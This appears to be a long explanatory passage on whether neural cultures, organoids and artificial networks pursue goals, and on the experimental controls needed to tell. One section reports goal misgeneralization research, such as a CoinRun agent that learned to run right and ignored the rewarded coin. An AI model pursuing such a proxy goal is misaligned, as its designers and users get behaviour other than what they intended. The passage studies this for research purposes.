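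But no one has tested her other two conditions, use and misrepresentation, in DishBrain. A researcher would have to change the activity that seems to represent the ball during play and see whether the paddle moves accordingly, then see whether correcting that activity corrects a miss. Even a positive result would show only that the culture represented the ball's position relative to the paddle, not that it represented a goal.

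## Pong with a gel, pole-balancing organoids and neurons in Doom

Pong scores can also improve when nothing in the loop is alive. In *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024) used a water-filled polymer instead of neurons like DishBrain's, and its rallies got longer as it played. In both set-ups, a computer translates between the game and the neurons or polymer. It can be hard to tell which part is responsible for a better score, and whether any part has a goal.

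### A gel that improves at Pong

The polymer was polyacrylamide gel soaked in weak salt water. It contains ions, which are charged particles, and a strong electric field makes them gather between the electrodes. The gel conducts better where they gather. When the field is off, the ions spread out much more slowly than they gathered, so the gel's conductivity at any point depends on its past stimulation.

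Strong and colleagues first demonstrated this without a game. A small sensing voltage produced a current of 0.8 milliamps. When they switched on a strong field next to the sensor, the current jumped to 2 milliamps, then climbed to 2.4 as ions collected. The current dropped when they switched the field off, but when they switched it on again, the current started from the level where it had stopped climbing, which is the effect the paper's title calls memory.

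The game had one paddle, a third as high as the playing area, and worked as follows:

1. The computer divided the playing area into six regions, in three rows of two. When the ball entered a region, a matching pair of electrodes applied a strong field to part of the gel.
2. Three sensors measured the current through the gel, one each for the top, middle and bottom rows.
3. The computer drew a parabola through the three readings and put the paddle at its peak. If the readings were 0.4 at the bottom, 0.8 in the middle and 0.6 at the top, the paddle would go a sixth of the way from the middle sensor's position to the top one's.
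4. If the paddle missed, the ball started again. The gel received no reward, punishment or other special signal after a hit or a miss.

Over 21 runs, the average rally rose from 4.3 hits to a peak of 5.1 after about half an hour, so the paddle went from returning about 81% of balls to about 84%. The success rate rose from 50% to 60% in the middle of the wall and from 79% to 87% at the bottom. At the top, the paddle rarely missed even at the start, probably because of a bias in the apparatus. The difference between early and late rallies was statistically significant (p = 0.00041), but the test pooled rallies from all the runs, and rallies from the same gel may resemble one another. After about 2,000 seconds, the current began to break the gel down.

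Strong and colleagues ran three control experiments:

- They recalculated the games with the three sensor readings in the wrong order. Rallies barely got above zero hits, and play got worse over time.
- They stimulated the wrong parts of the gel for each position of the ball. Rallies were far shorter than in the normal game and did not change significantly.
- They disconnected the stimulation. Rallies reached two hits at most and did not change significantly.

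The gel therefore needed accurate information about the ball. But none of these controls kept that information accurate while removing the paddle's effect on the game. If the researchers had replayed the ball's path from an earlier game, the ions would presumably have gathered in the same places and the paddle would have followed the ball just as well. The paper's explanation doesn't require the gel to respond to whether the paddle hit the ball.

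Most of the skill came from the rule for placing the paddle. Rallies were already above four hits before the gel had stored much, and Strong and colleagues attribute this to the rule. They call it the inference function and say it provides the goal. If the computer had put the paddle where the current was lowest, the same movement of ions would have taken the paddle away from the ball.

The paper claims that the gel has memory and leaves learning for later studies to demonstrate. It also compares the gel with neurons under the free-energy principle, since ions move in ways that reduce the gel's free energy. But a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl also reduces free energy in this physical sense. Friston's version requires an internal model of the world, and ions settling under a field don't show that the gel has one.

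Improvement that depends on the consequences of a system's own actions is a better test of learning or goals than improvement alone. If improvement alone were enough, the gel would have learned and had a goal, and so would any material whose slow physical changes happen to suit the rule used to read them. DishBrain does better than the gel on the stricter test. Kagan and colleagues' cultures did not improve when they received information about the ball but no feedback, and the gel did improve under that condition, so the gel's kind of memory doesn't explain the cultures' results.

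### Organoids that balance a pole

A *brain organoid* is a small three-dimensional cluster of neural tissue grown from stem cells. In their December 2024 preprint *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues connected mouse organoids to a simulated cart with a pole hinged to it. Balancing the pole is like balancing a ruler on the palm. Unlike a Pong paddle, which will hit some balls even if it never moves, the cart soon drops its pole if it stays still.

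DishBrain used the same layout of motor areas for every culture. Robbins and colleagues instead chose individual neurons in each organoid:

1. They recorded the organoid's spontaneous activity to find where single neurons probably were.
2. They stimulated each of these neurons 50 times and noted which others fired within 18 milliseconds, a sign of a direct connection.
3. They picked two neurons to receive information about the pole and two to control the cart, preferring strongly connected pairs. Between 5 and 12 other neurons would receive training signals.
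4. During an attempt, the rate of pulses to the input neurons encoded the pole's angle, and the firing of the output neurons determined how hard to push the cart and in which direction. The attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees.
5. After an attempt, the computer compared the average time of the last 5 attempts with that of the last 20. If the recent average was lower, it could send a training signal lasting about 0.3 seconds.

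Training signals came only between attempts, so a signal could help only by changing the tissue in a way that lasted into the next attempt. A signal sent during an attempt might have made the output neurons fire and steered the cart directly.

The choice of neurons mattered. The strength of their direct connections accounted for about 45% of the variation in each experiment's best performance. If an organoid never kept the pole up for more than 10 seconds in its first 15 minutes, the researchers chose other neurons. Some of the success therefore came from their search for a good circuit.

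The pole-balancing experiment compared three kinds of training. In the *null* condition, the organoid received no training signals. In the *random* condition, the computer stimulated five randomly chosen training neurons in random order. In the *adaptive* condition, a reinforcement-learning program chose which pair of neurons to stimulate. The program kept a value for each pair and raised that value if the organoid balanced the pole for longer after the pair was stimulated. It gave some of the credit to earlier signals as well as the latest.

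Training cycles usually lasted 15 minutes, with 45 minutes of rest between them. A cycle counted as successful if roughly a tenth of its attempts lasted longer than 20.5 seconds, a threshold that the best of several random controllers reached only 1% of the time.

| Training signals | Cycles | Successful cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
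| Adaptive in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

*Cell Reports* published the study in 2026. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* gives success rates of 46% for adaptive training and 4.5% for random training. The 46% is for "consistent" adaptive training, so it corresponds to the last row of the table, not the 22.8% in the row above. The accompanying data record (Robbins 2025) lists 432 cycles, the same total as the preprint's four conditions, so the slight differences from the preprint probably reflect a revised analysis, not new experiments.

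Comparing 46% with 4.5% exaggerates what the program's choices achieved. The organoids that received only adaptive training were in separate experiments, so they may have differed in tissue, neurons chosen or amount of training. Comparing 22.8% with 4.4% is fairer because those figures come from experiments that alternated between conditions, and it still favours adaptive training by a factor of five. However, adaptive signals stimulated two neurons while random ones stimulated five. Stimulating random pairs would show how much the program's choices mattered.

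The cycles were not independent either, because good performance tended to cluster over several hours. 92 cycles therefore provide less evidence than 92 separate organoids would, but the preprint's comparison of adaptive with random training (p = 0.001) treats each cycle as a separate result.

According to UC Santa Cruz, performance had returned to its starting level after the 45-minute rest. Robbins described the result as short-term learning, and his colleague David Haussler suggested that lasting improvement might require organoids with several brain regions.

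### Whose goal the training serves

Success brought the tissue no reward, and nothing else in the experiment gave it a reason to keep the pole up. After a run of failures, the tissue received pulses that changed how it responded, and the program kept whichever pulses had worked. Robbins compared the program to "an artificial coach", but a coach usually works with a player who wants to win. Keith Hengen, a biologist not involved in the study, said the tissue had "no goals to pursue".

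If the researchers had changed the program to favour short attempts over long ones, it would have begun to choose signals that made the pole fall sooner, and the tissue would have changed accordingly. Under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition, the program is a plausible agent because it would choose different signals if those signals had different effects. The tissue is part of what the program acts on. Even if the tissue kept the changes after training ended, that would not mean it had the program's aim.

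The program did not intervene during attempts, so whatever improved must have been in the organoid's tissue, which held the skill for a few minutes. The standard for judging that skill was in the program. Chao and colleagues' simulated animat and its training program divided the work in much the same way.

An experiment could test whether the tissue contributes more than this. Once an organoid was balancing the pole well, the experimenter could switch off the training program and reverse the cart's controls. If the organoid recovered without further training signals, its adaptation would not depend on the program. If it recovered only with the program running, the case for treating the program as the agent would be stronger.

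### Neurons in Doom

In February 2026 Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, posted a video of 200,000 human neurons playing *Doom*, a 1993 game in which the player walks through corridors and shoots enemies. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the character explored, fired its weapons and died often. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs described what the neurons appeared to do as "adaptive, real-time goal-directed learning", but warned against saying that cells in a dish enjoy playing.

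The independent programmer Sean Cole built the system and describes it in *doom-neuron*. An artificial network called the *encoder* turns information about the game into electrical stimulation, choosing its frequency, its strength and which electrodes deliver it. A *decoder* counts the electrical spikes the cells produce in response and turns the counts into actions, such as moving, turning or firing. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the software. The algorithm can't calculate how a change in stimulation will affect the cells, so it learns by trial and error which patterns to send. The cells also receive feedback stimulation that depends on how the game is going.

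In DishBrain, a fixed rule translated the ball's position into pulses. The Doom encoder learns, so it could learn to play the game itself and use the cells only to relay its commands. If one pattern of pulses usually makes the cells fire in a way that the decoder turns into "turn left", the encoder can determine when to turn left by sending that pattern. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* makes this objection and suggests that the algorithm would probably play better if it controlled the game directly. Scientific American reports that the cells and algorithm together outperformed the algorithm alone, but gives no figures.

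Cole was also worried about the decoder. He found that a more complex version, with an extra layer of units, "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it begins to choose the actions itself. He thought this might be because he had tested it on random spikes from a simulator. For the video he used a simpler decoder:

z = Wx.

Here x is the list of spike counts, W is a table of weights that training adjusts, and z gives a score for each action. Many decoders also add a constant to each score, which would let the software favour an action, such as shooting, regardless of what the cells did, but Cole left these constants out.

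The decoder receives only spike counts, so without useful spikes it can't respond to what is on the screen. At most it can learn a fixed pattern of actions, such as constantly turning and shooting, which may still earn some reward. Cole tested for this by replacing the spikes with random numbers in one ablation and zeros in another. He reports that the system learned nothing in either case.

These ablations are good evidence against a decoder that plays the same way whatever the cells do, but they don't show that the cells learned. Cutting a cable also stops a message, even if the cable never learned anything. When the ablation uses zeros, the result follows from the formula. If x is 0, every action gets a score of 0, so the scores don't favor any action, however well the encoder has learned to play.

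Cole gives two replies to the objection that the encoder does all the learning. The first is that the cells don't just pass signals along in a fixed way, because their responses to the same stimulation change with their history. That alone doesn't show that the cells help, since changing responses might just make them harder to use. His second reply is more relevant. He froze the encoder's weights so that it could no longer learn, and the reward continued to improve. But he gives no figures, and he doesn't say whether he also froze the decoder, which goes on learning by default. The improvement could therefore have come from the cells, the decoder or both.

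### What the runs without cells can show

The magazine *R&D World* ran the ablations itself. Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, describes 451 games on a powerful graphics processor and 150 on a laptop. Scores could go as low as −1,000, and Buntz counted any game above −600 as a breakthrough. On the graphics processor, 27% of games were breakthroughs with the spike signal intact, compared with 7% when random numbers replaced it and 8% when zeros did. The character never killed anything, so a higher score mostly meant surviving longer.

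The runs used no living cells. Buntz acknowledges that they therefore can't confirm that neurons learn, but concludes that the structured signal matters and that the decoder does use its input.

The claim about structure depends on where the "intact" spikes came from, which Buntz doesn't specify. According to Cortical Labs' *CL SDK*, the simulator generates spikes at random unless the user supplies a recording. Cortical Labs' *Simulator-Only Components* adds that a simulated source ignores stimulation unless programmed to respond. If Buntz used the default settings, the encoder's signals never reached the decoder in any of the three conditions, and the "intact" spikes had nothing to do with the game. The 27% would then be how often the software could pass the mark without any information about the screen.

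In that case, the difference between the conditions must have some other cause. It may come from the kind of numbers the decoder received. According to documentation on Mintlify, the random ablation supplies numbers between 0 and 1, while the normal input consists of whole spike counts. The difference could also be due to chance. The runs used 15 random seeds, numbers that determine a program's random choices, including a network's starting weights. Some seeds led to rapid improvement and others to none. With only ten games per seed in each condition, a few lucky seeds could account for much of the gap.

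The runs show that changing the numbers fed to the decoder can change the score, but they can't establish that living neurons learned, or even that information about the game passed through anything used in their place.

### Where the system ends

The best evidence is about the whole system, although the headline claim is about the neurons. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Cole's code describes the device holding the cells as performing "NO computation", because its program only relays signals. The artificial networks, the game and the reward calculation run elsewhere. Counting only the dish as the system leaves out most of the machinery that adapts to the score, while counting everything brings in an ordinary reinforcement-learning program that could adapt to the score without any cells.

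A combined system can pass a test for goals because one of its parts would pass alone. The gel's success relied on a rule that put the paddle in the right place, and the organoids' training relied on a program that kept track of what worked. An experimenter must replace a part or hold it fixed, leaving the rest unchanged, to find out what it contributes.

In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) kept the encoder and decoder software fixed during each learning phase, so any adaptation had to happen in the cells. Their cultures steered a simulated animal around a grid of 36 squares in search of food. The cells received one signal when the smell of food was strongest in front, another when it was strongest to the left, and a third when it was strongest to the right or behind. The cells' activity made the animal turn left, turn right or move forward.

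The researchers, from Cortical Labs and Honda, used 26 cultures to test 1,296 ways of encoding the smell as pulses. They retested the best 64 four times each and found 12 that consistently produced learning. Cultures using those 12 outperformed a standard reinforcement-learning network given the same number of moves to practise with. But each run had at most 150 moves, and such networks usually need far more practice. The comparison suggests that the cells can adapt quickly, but it doesn't show that they would play better in the long run.

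A search through so many settings can also find some that work by chance. If each setting had a 1% chance of looking successful, about 13 of the 1,296 would. The retests reduce this problem, but the best check would be to fix the 12 settings and try them on cultures that weren't used to choose them.

### Controls for a convincing study

A study that claims that living cells learned a task, or pursued a goal in it, would need to exclude several other explanations:

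| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The software learns, and the cells only pass signals on | Freeze the encoder and the decoder, and measure whether play still improves |
| Any material that carries the signals would do as well | Replace the cells with a gel, or with a fixed artificial network that responds to stimulation, and train the software in the same way |
| The cells make a good algorithm worse | Let the algorithm control the game directly, with the same amount of practice |
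| The training signals steer the player | Send them only between attempts, as Robbins and colleagues did |
| Stimulation improves play whatever the player does | Record the training signals one culture receives, and send them to another at the same times |
| The researchers found a lucky circuit or setting | Fix every choice in advance and test it on new cultures |
| A few good cultures or seeds account for the result | Compare averages for each culture or seed, not individual games |
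| The goal belongs to the training program | Switch the program off, then change what the actions do or what the outcome is worth |

One way to test whether the cells' learning matters is to replace them with a fixed artificial network that turns each pattern of stimulation into a reliable but arbitrary pattern of spikes. This keeps the link between the encoder and the decoder but removes the ability to learn. If the software played Doom just as well through that network, the neurons' learning would be contributing nothing to the score. Replacing the cells with zeros or random numbers would break the link, so it would stop the game even if the cells only passed signals along.

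Even if several of these controls succeeded, they might show only that the cells had learned a useful response. Freezing the software would show that the learning happened in the cells, and the recorded signals would show whether that learning depended on what the cells had done. To show that the cells had the goal, the experimenter would need an outcome to devalue. Nobody has identified one for the pole-balancing organoids, because the only thing that depended on how long the pole stayed up was a signal that the program chose.

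## Goals and plans inside artificial neural networks

Designers who train an artificial network with rewards choose which outcome the training favours, but the network may learn to pursue something else that happened to coincide with the reward. Two older experiments showed this by moving the rewarded object, and one of them also changed the network's internal activity.

### The coin and the end of the level

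CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the character still ran skilfully to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin.

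The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

In training, getting the coin, reaching the wall and moving right all took the same moves and earned the same reward, so the reward could not have settled which goal the network learned. To test whether the goal was reaching the wall or moving right, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall. It went through all 114 times it reached the wall, and kept moving right, so the wall was not its goal. The coin probably wasn't either, because *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that the internal state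 of a CoinRun agent does not represent the coin.

Even "move right" describes only part of the system. The training method used an *actor*, which selects the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, even though the actor ran straight through it. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the estimates.

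The network became much better at going to the coin when just 2% of its training levels had a randomly placed coin, even though the reward stayed the same. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere. Training can favour one possible goal over another only if it includes situations where the two goals require different moves.

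Sometimes it is unclear which goal would be the right one. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another network for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward was consistent with either goal, reaching yellow objects or reaching diagonal lines.

One objection is that a network that always moves right is following a rule and has no goal. Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to calculate the probability that simulated players in a small grid were agents. The probability was above 99.9% for a player that always went to the goal's old location, and about 7% for a player that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. However, the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and "move right" is a much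 simpler rule than finding a particular square from anywhere in a maze.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one trained only on mazes with the cheese in the top right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time.

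Mini and colleagues could predict the network's choices with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in each maze. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. They concluded that the network had several goals and that the situation determined which one it pursued.

They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. Its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of values. Eleven channels seemed to track the cheese. To test this, the researchers replaced the activity in those channels with the network's activity in another maze. The network's preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

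Changing one of 32,768 values often redirected the network to the matching part of the maze. This didn't work everywhere, and moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the experiments fit a more modest description, that the channels represent where the cheese is and editing them gives the network false information. When the copied activity placed the cheese far from the corner, the network did not go to it, just as it often did not go to real cheese there. The edit seems to have changed where the cheese appeared to be without changing the network's preferences. To find a representation of the goal, researchers would need to find activity that determines whether the network seeks the cheese or the corner.

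### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner early on can make the level impossible. Researchers have studied a type of network that learned the game from rewards alone. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, but it has a memory and processes each picture of the board several times before it moves.

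Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained probes to read two things about each square from the network's activity: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. In each case, "never" was also a possible answer.

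A probe might work out a route itself instead of reading it from the network's activity. To check for this, the researchers trained similar probes on the board instead of the activity, and these did far worse. The main probes also had only 160 adjustable numbers and received the activity for one square at a time, so they had little capacity to solve the puzzle themselves.

The decoded directions usually joined into paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a direct route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the direct route turned out to be blocked.

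To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer, the player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random patterns of similar size had the intended effect at most 34% of the time on average. Unlike the edits to the maze network, these edits changed the network's planned actions without changing where it registered the boxes or targets.

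In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test, using difficult levels that were not designed for it. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. Changing the network activity that the probe used redirected a box as intended 49% of the time. This rose to 82.5% when they tried every alternative direction and left out pushes that would obviously ruin the level. When they stopped interfering, the network usually went back to a better plan, which is some evidence that it persists towards a goal.

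A second probe predicted the player's own movements fairly well, but changing that activity altered the player's move only 7% of the time.

The effect of extra thinking time provides separate evidence of planning. Researchers can show the network the same board several times before letting it move. It receives no new information, so a rule that matched each board to a move would gain nothing. Six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, with larger gains on harder levels. The decoded plans became longer and more accurate during those steps. On levels the network solved only with the extra steps, it tended to push its first box about four steps too early without them. Bush and colleagues also found that the ability to benefit from extra time developed during training along with the decoded plans.

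The network also seems to have learned to gain time to plan. At the start of a level it sometimes walked in a circle, although every step reduced its reward. Its decoded plans improved faster during these circles than at other times, and giving it six thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained a version that was penalized less for standing still than for moving, it often stood still instead of circling.

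A follow-up explains part of the mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found channels that store the planned directions. The plan develops in roughly three stages:

1. Activity appears next to the boxes and targets.
2. The connections between channels extend each path one square at a time. They encode how a move changes position, which is part of a world model.
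3. At an obstacle, negative values spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another path can take over.

Clearing the memory of the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Clearing only 37 of the path channels still reduced the success rate by 41.3%, so the difference was not only due to the number of channels.

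The 2024 study found no sign that the network generates several complete plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value. Whether the network evaluates plans therefore depends on whether erasing a blocked path counts as evaluation. It seems reasonable to count it, since the network drops a route because of where the route would lead.

The goal itself is harder to find. Some channels represent where the targets are, but the goal of filling them is built into the connections that start paths at those locations, much as the dimensions of Watt's governor set its target speed. There is no way to instruct this network to leave one target empty.

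### A language model in a grid world

People can give a language model a new goal in words. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. They gave it a text grid with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal, and instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model wrote out some reasoning, gave one move, and then received the updated grid.

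Arghal and colleagues tested the model on five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid. They counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest route. The model made correct moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It made no mistakes on grids without inner walls, but only 66.6% of its moves were correct in dense mazes.

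The next test changed how a grid looked without making it harder. The researchers rotated it, reflected it, swapped its rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference over 300 pairs of grids. A model that relied on the goal usually being on the right, for example, would have done worse, as the CoinRun agent did.

They then added keys:

| Grid | What happened |
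|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way, and a key opens it | The model collected the key and reached the goal in every run |
| There is a key but no door | It collected the useless key in 17% of runs |
| Two equally short routes lead to the goal, one with a useless key on it | It collected the key in 67.3% of runs |

The first result shows that the model could take a necessary intermediate step. In the second grid, 75% of its incorrect moves were towards the key, though it made few incorrect moves overall. In the third, taking the route with the key had no disadvantage, but a player with no preference would presumably take it about half the time. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs when the key was present and 75.5% when it was absent. With about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

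### Decoded maps and decoded plans

A wrong move may be sensible if the system misrepresents where things are. To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The probe took that activity and a square's coordinates as input, and classified the square as a wall, the goal, the player or empty.

The probe was right about 70% of the time. Its best result was 75.7%, on 11 by 11 grids, where a simpler, linear probe reached 39.1%. The decoded maps were blurred, with several neighbouring squares often labelled as the goal, but the probe's top prediction was on average less than two squares from the real one. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

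The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were correct on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many errors came from a poor internal map, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

The evidence for this is weaker than the figure suggests. The real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, averaging about 87%. Of the moves that did not fit the decoded map, 61% to 87% were still right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size. The model may therefore have been using information that the probe missed, since the model could go back to the text of the grid as it reasoned. Testing the same errors against maps with random mistakes of a similar size would show how many of the errors a wrong map explains by chance.

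Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing one square for the goal and one for the player discards information about the model's uncertainty. When they allowed three to ten possible positions for each, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct, so some of that improvement is automatic.

They also tried to decode the model's next ten moves. A decoder that produced all ten at once got the first one right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing each move at random. But a decoder that had learned only that routes often continue in a straight line would also beat random guessing. After reasoning, the decoder did better on the first four moves but worse on longer sequences, so reasoning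 seems to emphasize the next move at the expense of the longer plan.

If the decoder had solved the maze itself, a larger decoder should have done better, but the two-layer decoder beat the four-layer one overall. This is useful evidence that it didn't, although a larger decoder can also do worse because it has too few examples to learn from. The Sokoban studies had a stronger check, since changing the decoded plan changed what the player did.

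### Information that can be read but does not guide action

Arghal and colleagues made pairs of grids in which moving the player or the goal changed the correct move. They copied GPT-OSS-20B's activity at one of three layers from its run on one grid into its run on the other. The intervention mostly failed, and the model's move never changed in 456 attempts.

Copying the activity at every layer at once did change the move, but only when it was done at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. The move stayed the same in all 144 cases where both grids called for the same one, so the copying had not simply disrupted the model. But replacing everything the model computed from the grid is close to giving it another grid, so this result doesn't show which activity stores the map or whether the model uses the map that the probe decoded.

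By Harding's conditions, the study shows that the network contains information about the grid, but not that it uses that information. The researchers think the information may be spread over many layers, so that changing one layer has no effect. That is plausible, but it is also plausible that the decoded map is a by-product the network does not use.

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap in GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The models moved around 5 by 5 grids and could observe only the squares next to them. They often went back and forth between two squares. A linear probe used the models' internal activity to estimate how good each possible move was. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe picked the best move in 99.7% of situations, while the model picked it in 62.3%. In 37.5% of situations, the probe was right and the model was wrong.

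The probe also did well where the player had to go round an obstacle, so it had learned more than the straight-line distance to the goal. However, the "best" move was defined by assuming that every unseen square was free, and a model might reasonably have allowed for obstacles there.

Pushing the activity along the direction that the probe read had small and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues then learned a different direction from how the activity changed when they marked a square as blocked instead of free. Pushing along this second direction changed the models' choices more reliably, especially in later layers. In a simulated online shop, using the probe to choose an action and the second direction to promote it raised the larger Qwen model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452. The best direction for reading information from a network may therefore differ from the best one for changing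 how the network uses it.

If a probe can extract the better move from a model that doesn't make it, the model may lack the goal, or it may have no way of using the information the probe extracts. The same uncertainty applies to capability-adjusted scores like those of Everitt and colleagues.

Probes also depend on their labels. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss Xu and Rivera's proposal to detect goal-directedness itself by training classifiers on the activity of networks trained in two different ways. A classifier can learn to distinguish the two kinds of training, but to label one kind as goal-directed, researchers have to assume that only that kind produces goals.

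Grids are easy to label because every square has definite contents and every move can be judged right or wrong. A goal like giving good advice has no comparable map to decode. Even within grids, results may not carry over to slightly different tasks. When Arghal and colleagues hid part of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and known dead ends, and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked needlessly. The researchers left those grids out of the main study because they could not tell whether a model was unable to reach the goal or was not pursuing it.

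### Goals from prompts and goals from training

GPT-OSS-20B's goal of reaching the marked square came from the prompt. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe how to tell where a model's state is stored by starting a new conversation, which removes anything that depended on the earlier text but leaves anything stored in the weights. Nothing in a new conversation would prompt GPT-OSS-20B to look for that square, whereas the CoinRun agent moves right every time it plays.

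A goal can guide a system even if someone else supplied it. A courier gets each address from a customer and goes there because the parcel has to be delivered there. Training gave the language model a general tendency to follow the instructions in prompts, along with other tendencies that may interfere.

The useless keys may be an example. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the instruction to take the shortest route. Langosco and colleagues earlier found something similar in a network that earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the network collected all of them before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half.

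The prompt could also have caused the detours. It explained that keys unlock doors and stressed that the model had to pick up the key before it could open a door. A model that followed this too literally would collect keys even if training had not made it favor them. An experimenter could test this by leaving out the explanation, or by calling the same object a pebble. If leaving out the explanation alone stopped the detours, the prompt would be the likely cause. If they continued until the object was no longer called a key, an association from training would be more likely.

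A direct test of a prompted goal is to change it halfway through a run, for instance by telling the model to go to a different square or to avoid the first one. If the model changed course at once, the instruction would be guiding it. Moves that stayed the same under every instruction would point to tendencies from training.

### Changing the value of a language model's outcomes

Some 2026 studies resemble the tests psychologists use on rats. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapted an experiment in which people kept pursuing a goal long after another had become better. The study measured how much better the alternative had to be before a model was as likely to switch as to continue. Most models differed from the human average. The human data were public, so a model that behaved like people might have learned to do so from them.

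*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examined how small language models respond when a familiar action stops working. The models were trained first on the games of a player that weighed the evidence correctly, then with rewards. Before the reward training, they switched to another action after a failure about as often as that player would. Rewards made them more decisive, but not generally more likely to repeat a failing action. But if switching was rare in the original games, rewards made it even rarer, because the models seldom switched and so were seldom rewarded for it. As with the coin, what the system learned depended on which situations came up in training.

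*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses a method closer to contingency degradation. It compared identical copies of a model. One earned a reward with probability 0.9 for a particular answer and 0.1 for any other, so its contingency was 0.8. The other received the same rewards whatever it answered, so its contingency was 0. Schulz and Scheuber report that in an experiment of this kind, the copies that had control later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. This shows that control over rewards can have a lasting effect on a model, but not whether a model gives up an answer that no longer earns rewards.

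Schulz and Scheuber also set out how an outcome devaluation experiment on a language-model agent could work, though they have not run it:

1. Train an agent to earn different outcomes by responding to different cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
2. Make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent.
3. Test both copies without feedback.
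4. Check whether the agent still knows which response earns which outcome.

If only the copy with long training kept responding for the worthless outcome, its behavior would resemble that of a rat with a habit. But language models have learned from many texts about habits, and might produce the expected pattern for that reason. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore give an untrained copy a written account of the long training. If that copy behaved the same way, the written account alone might explain the result.

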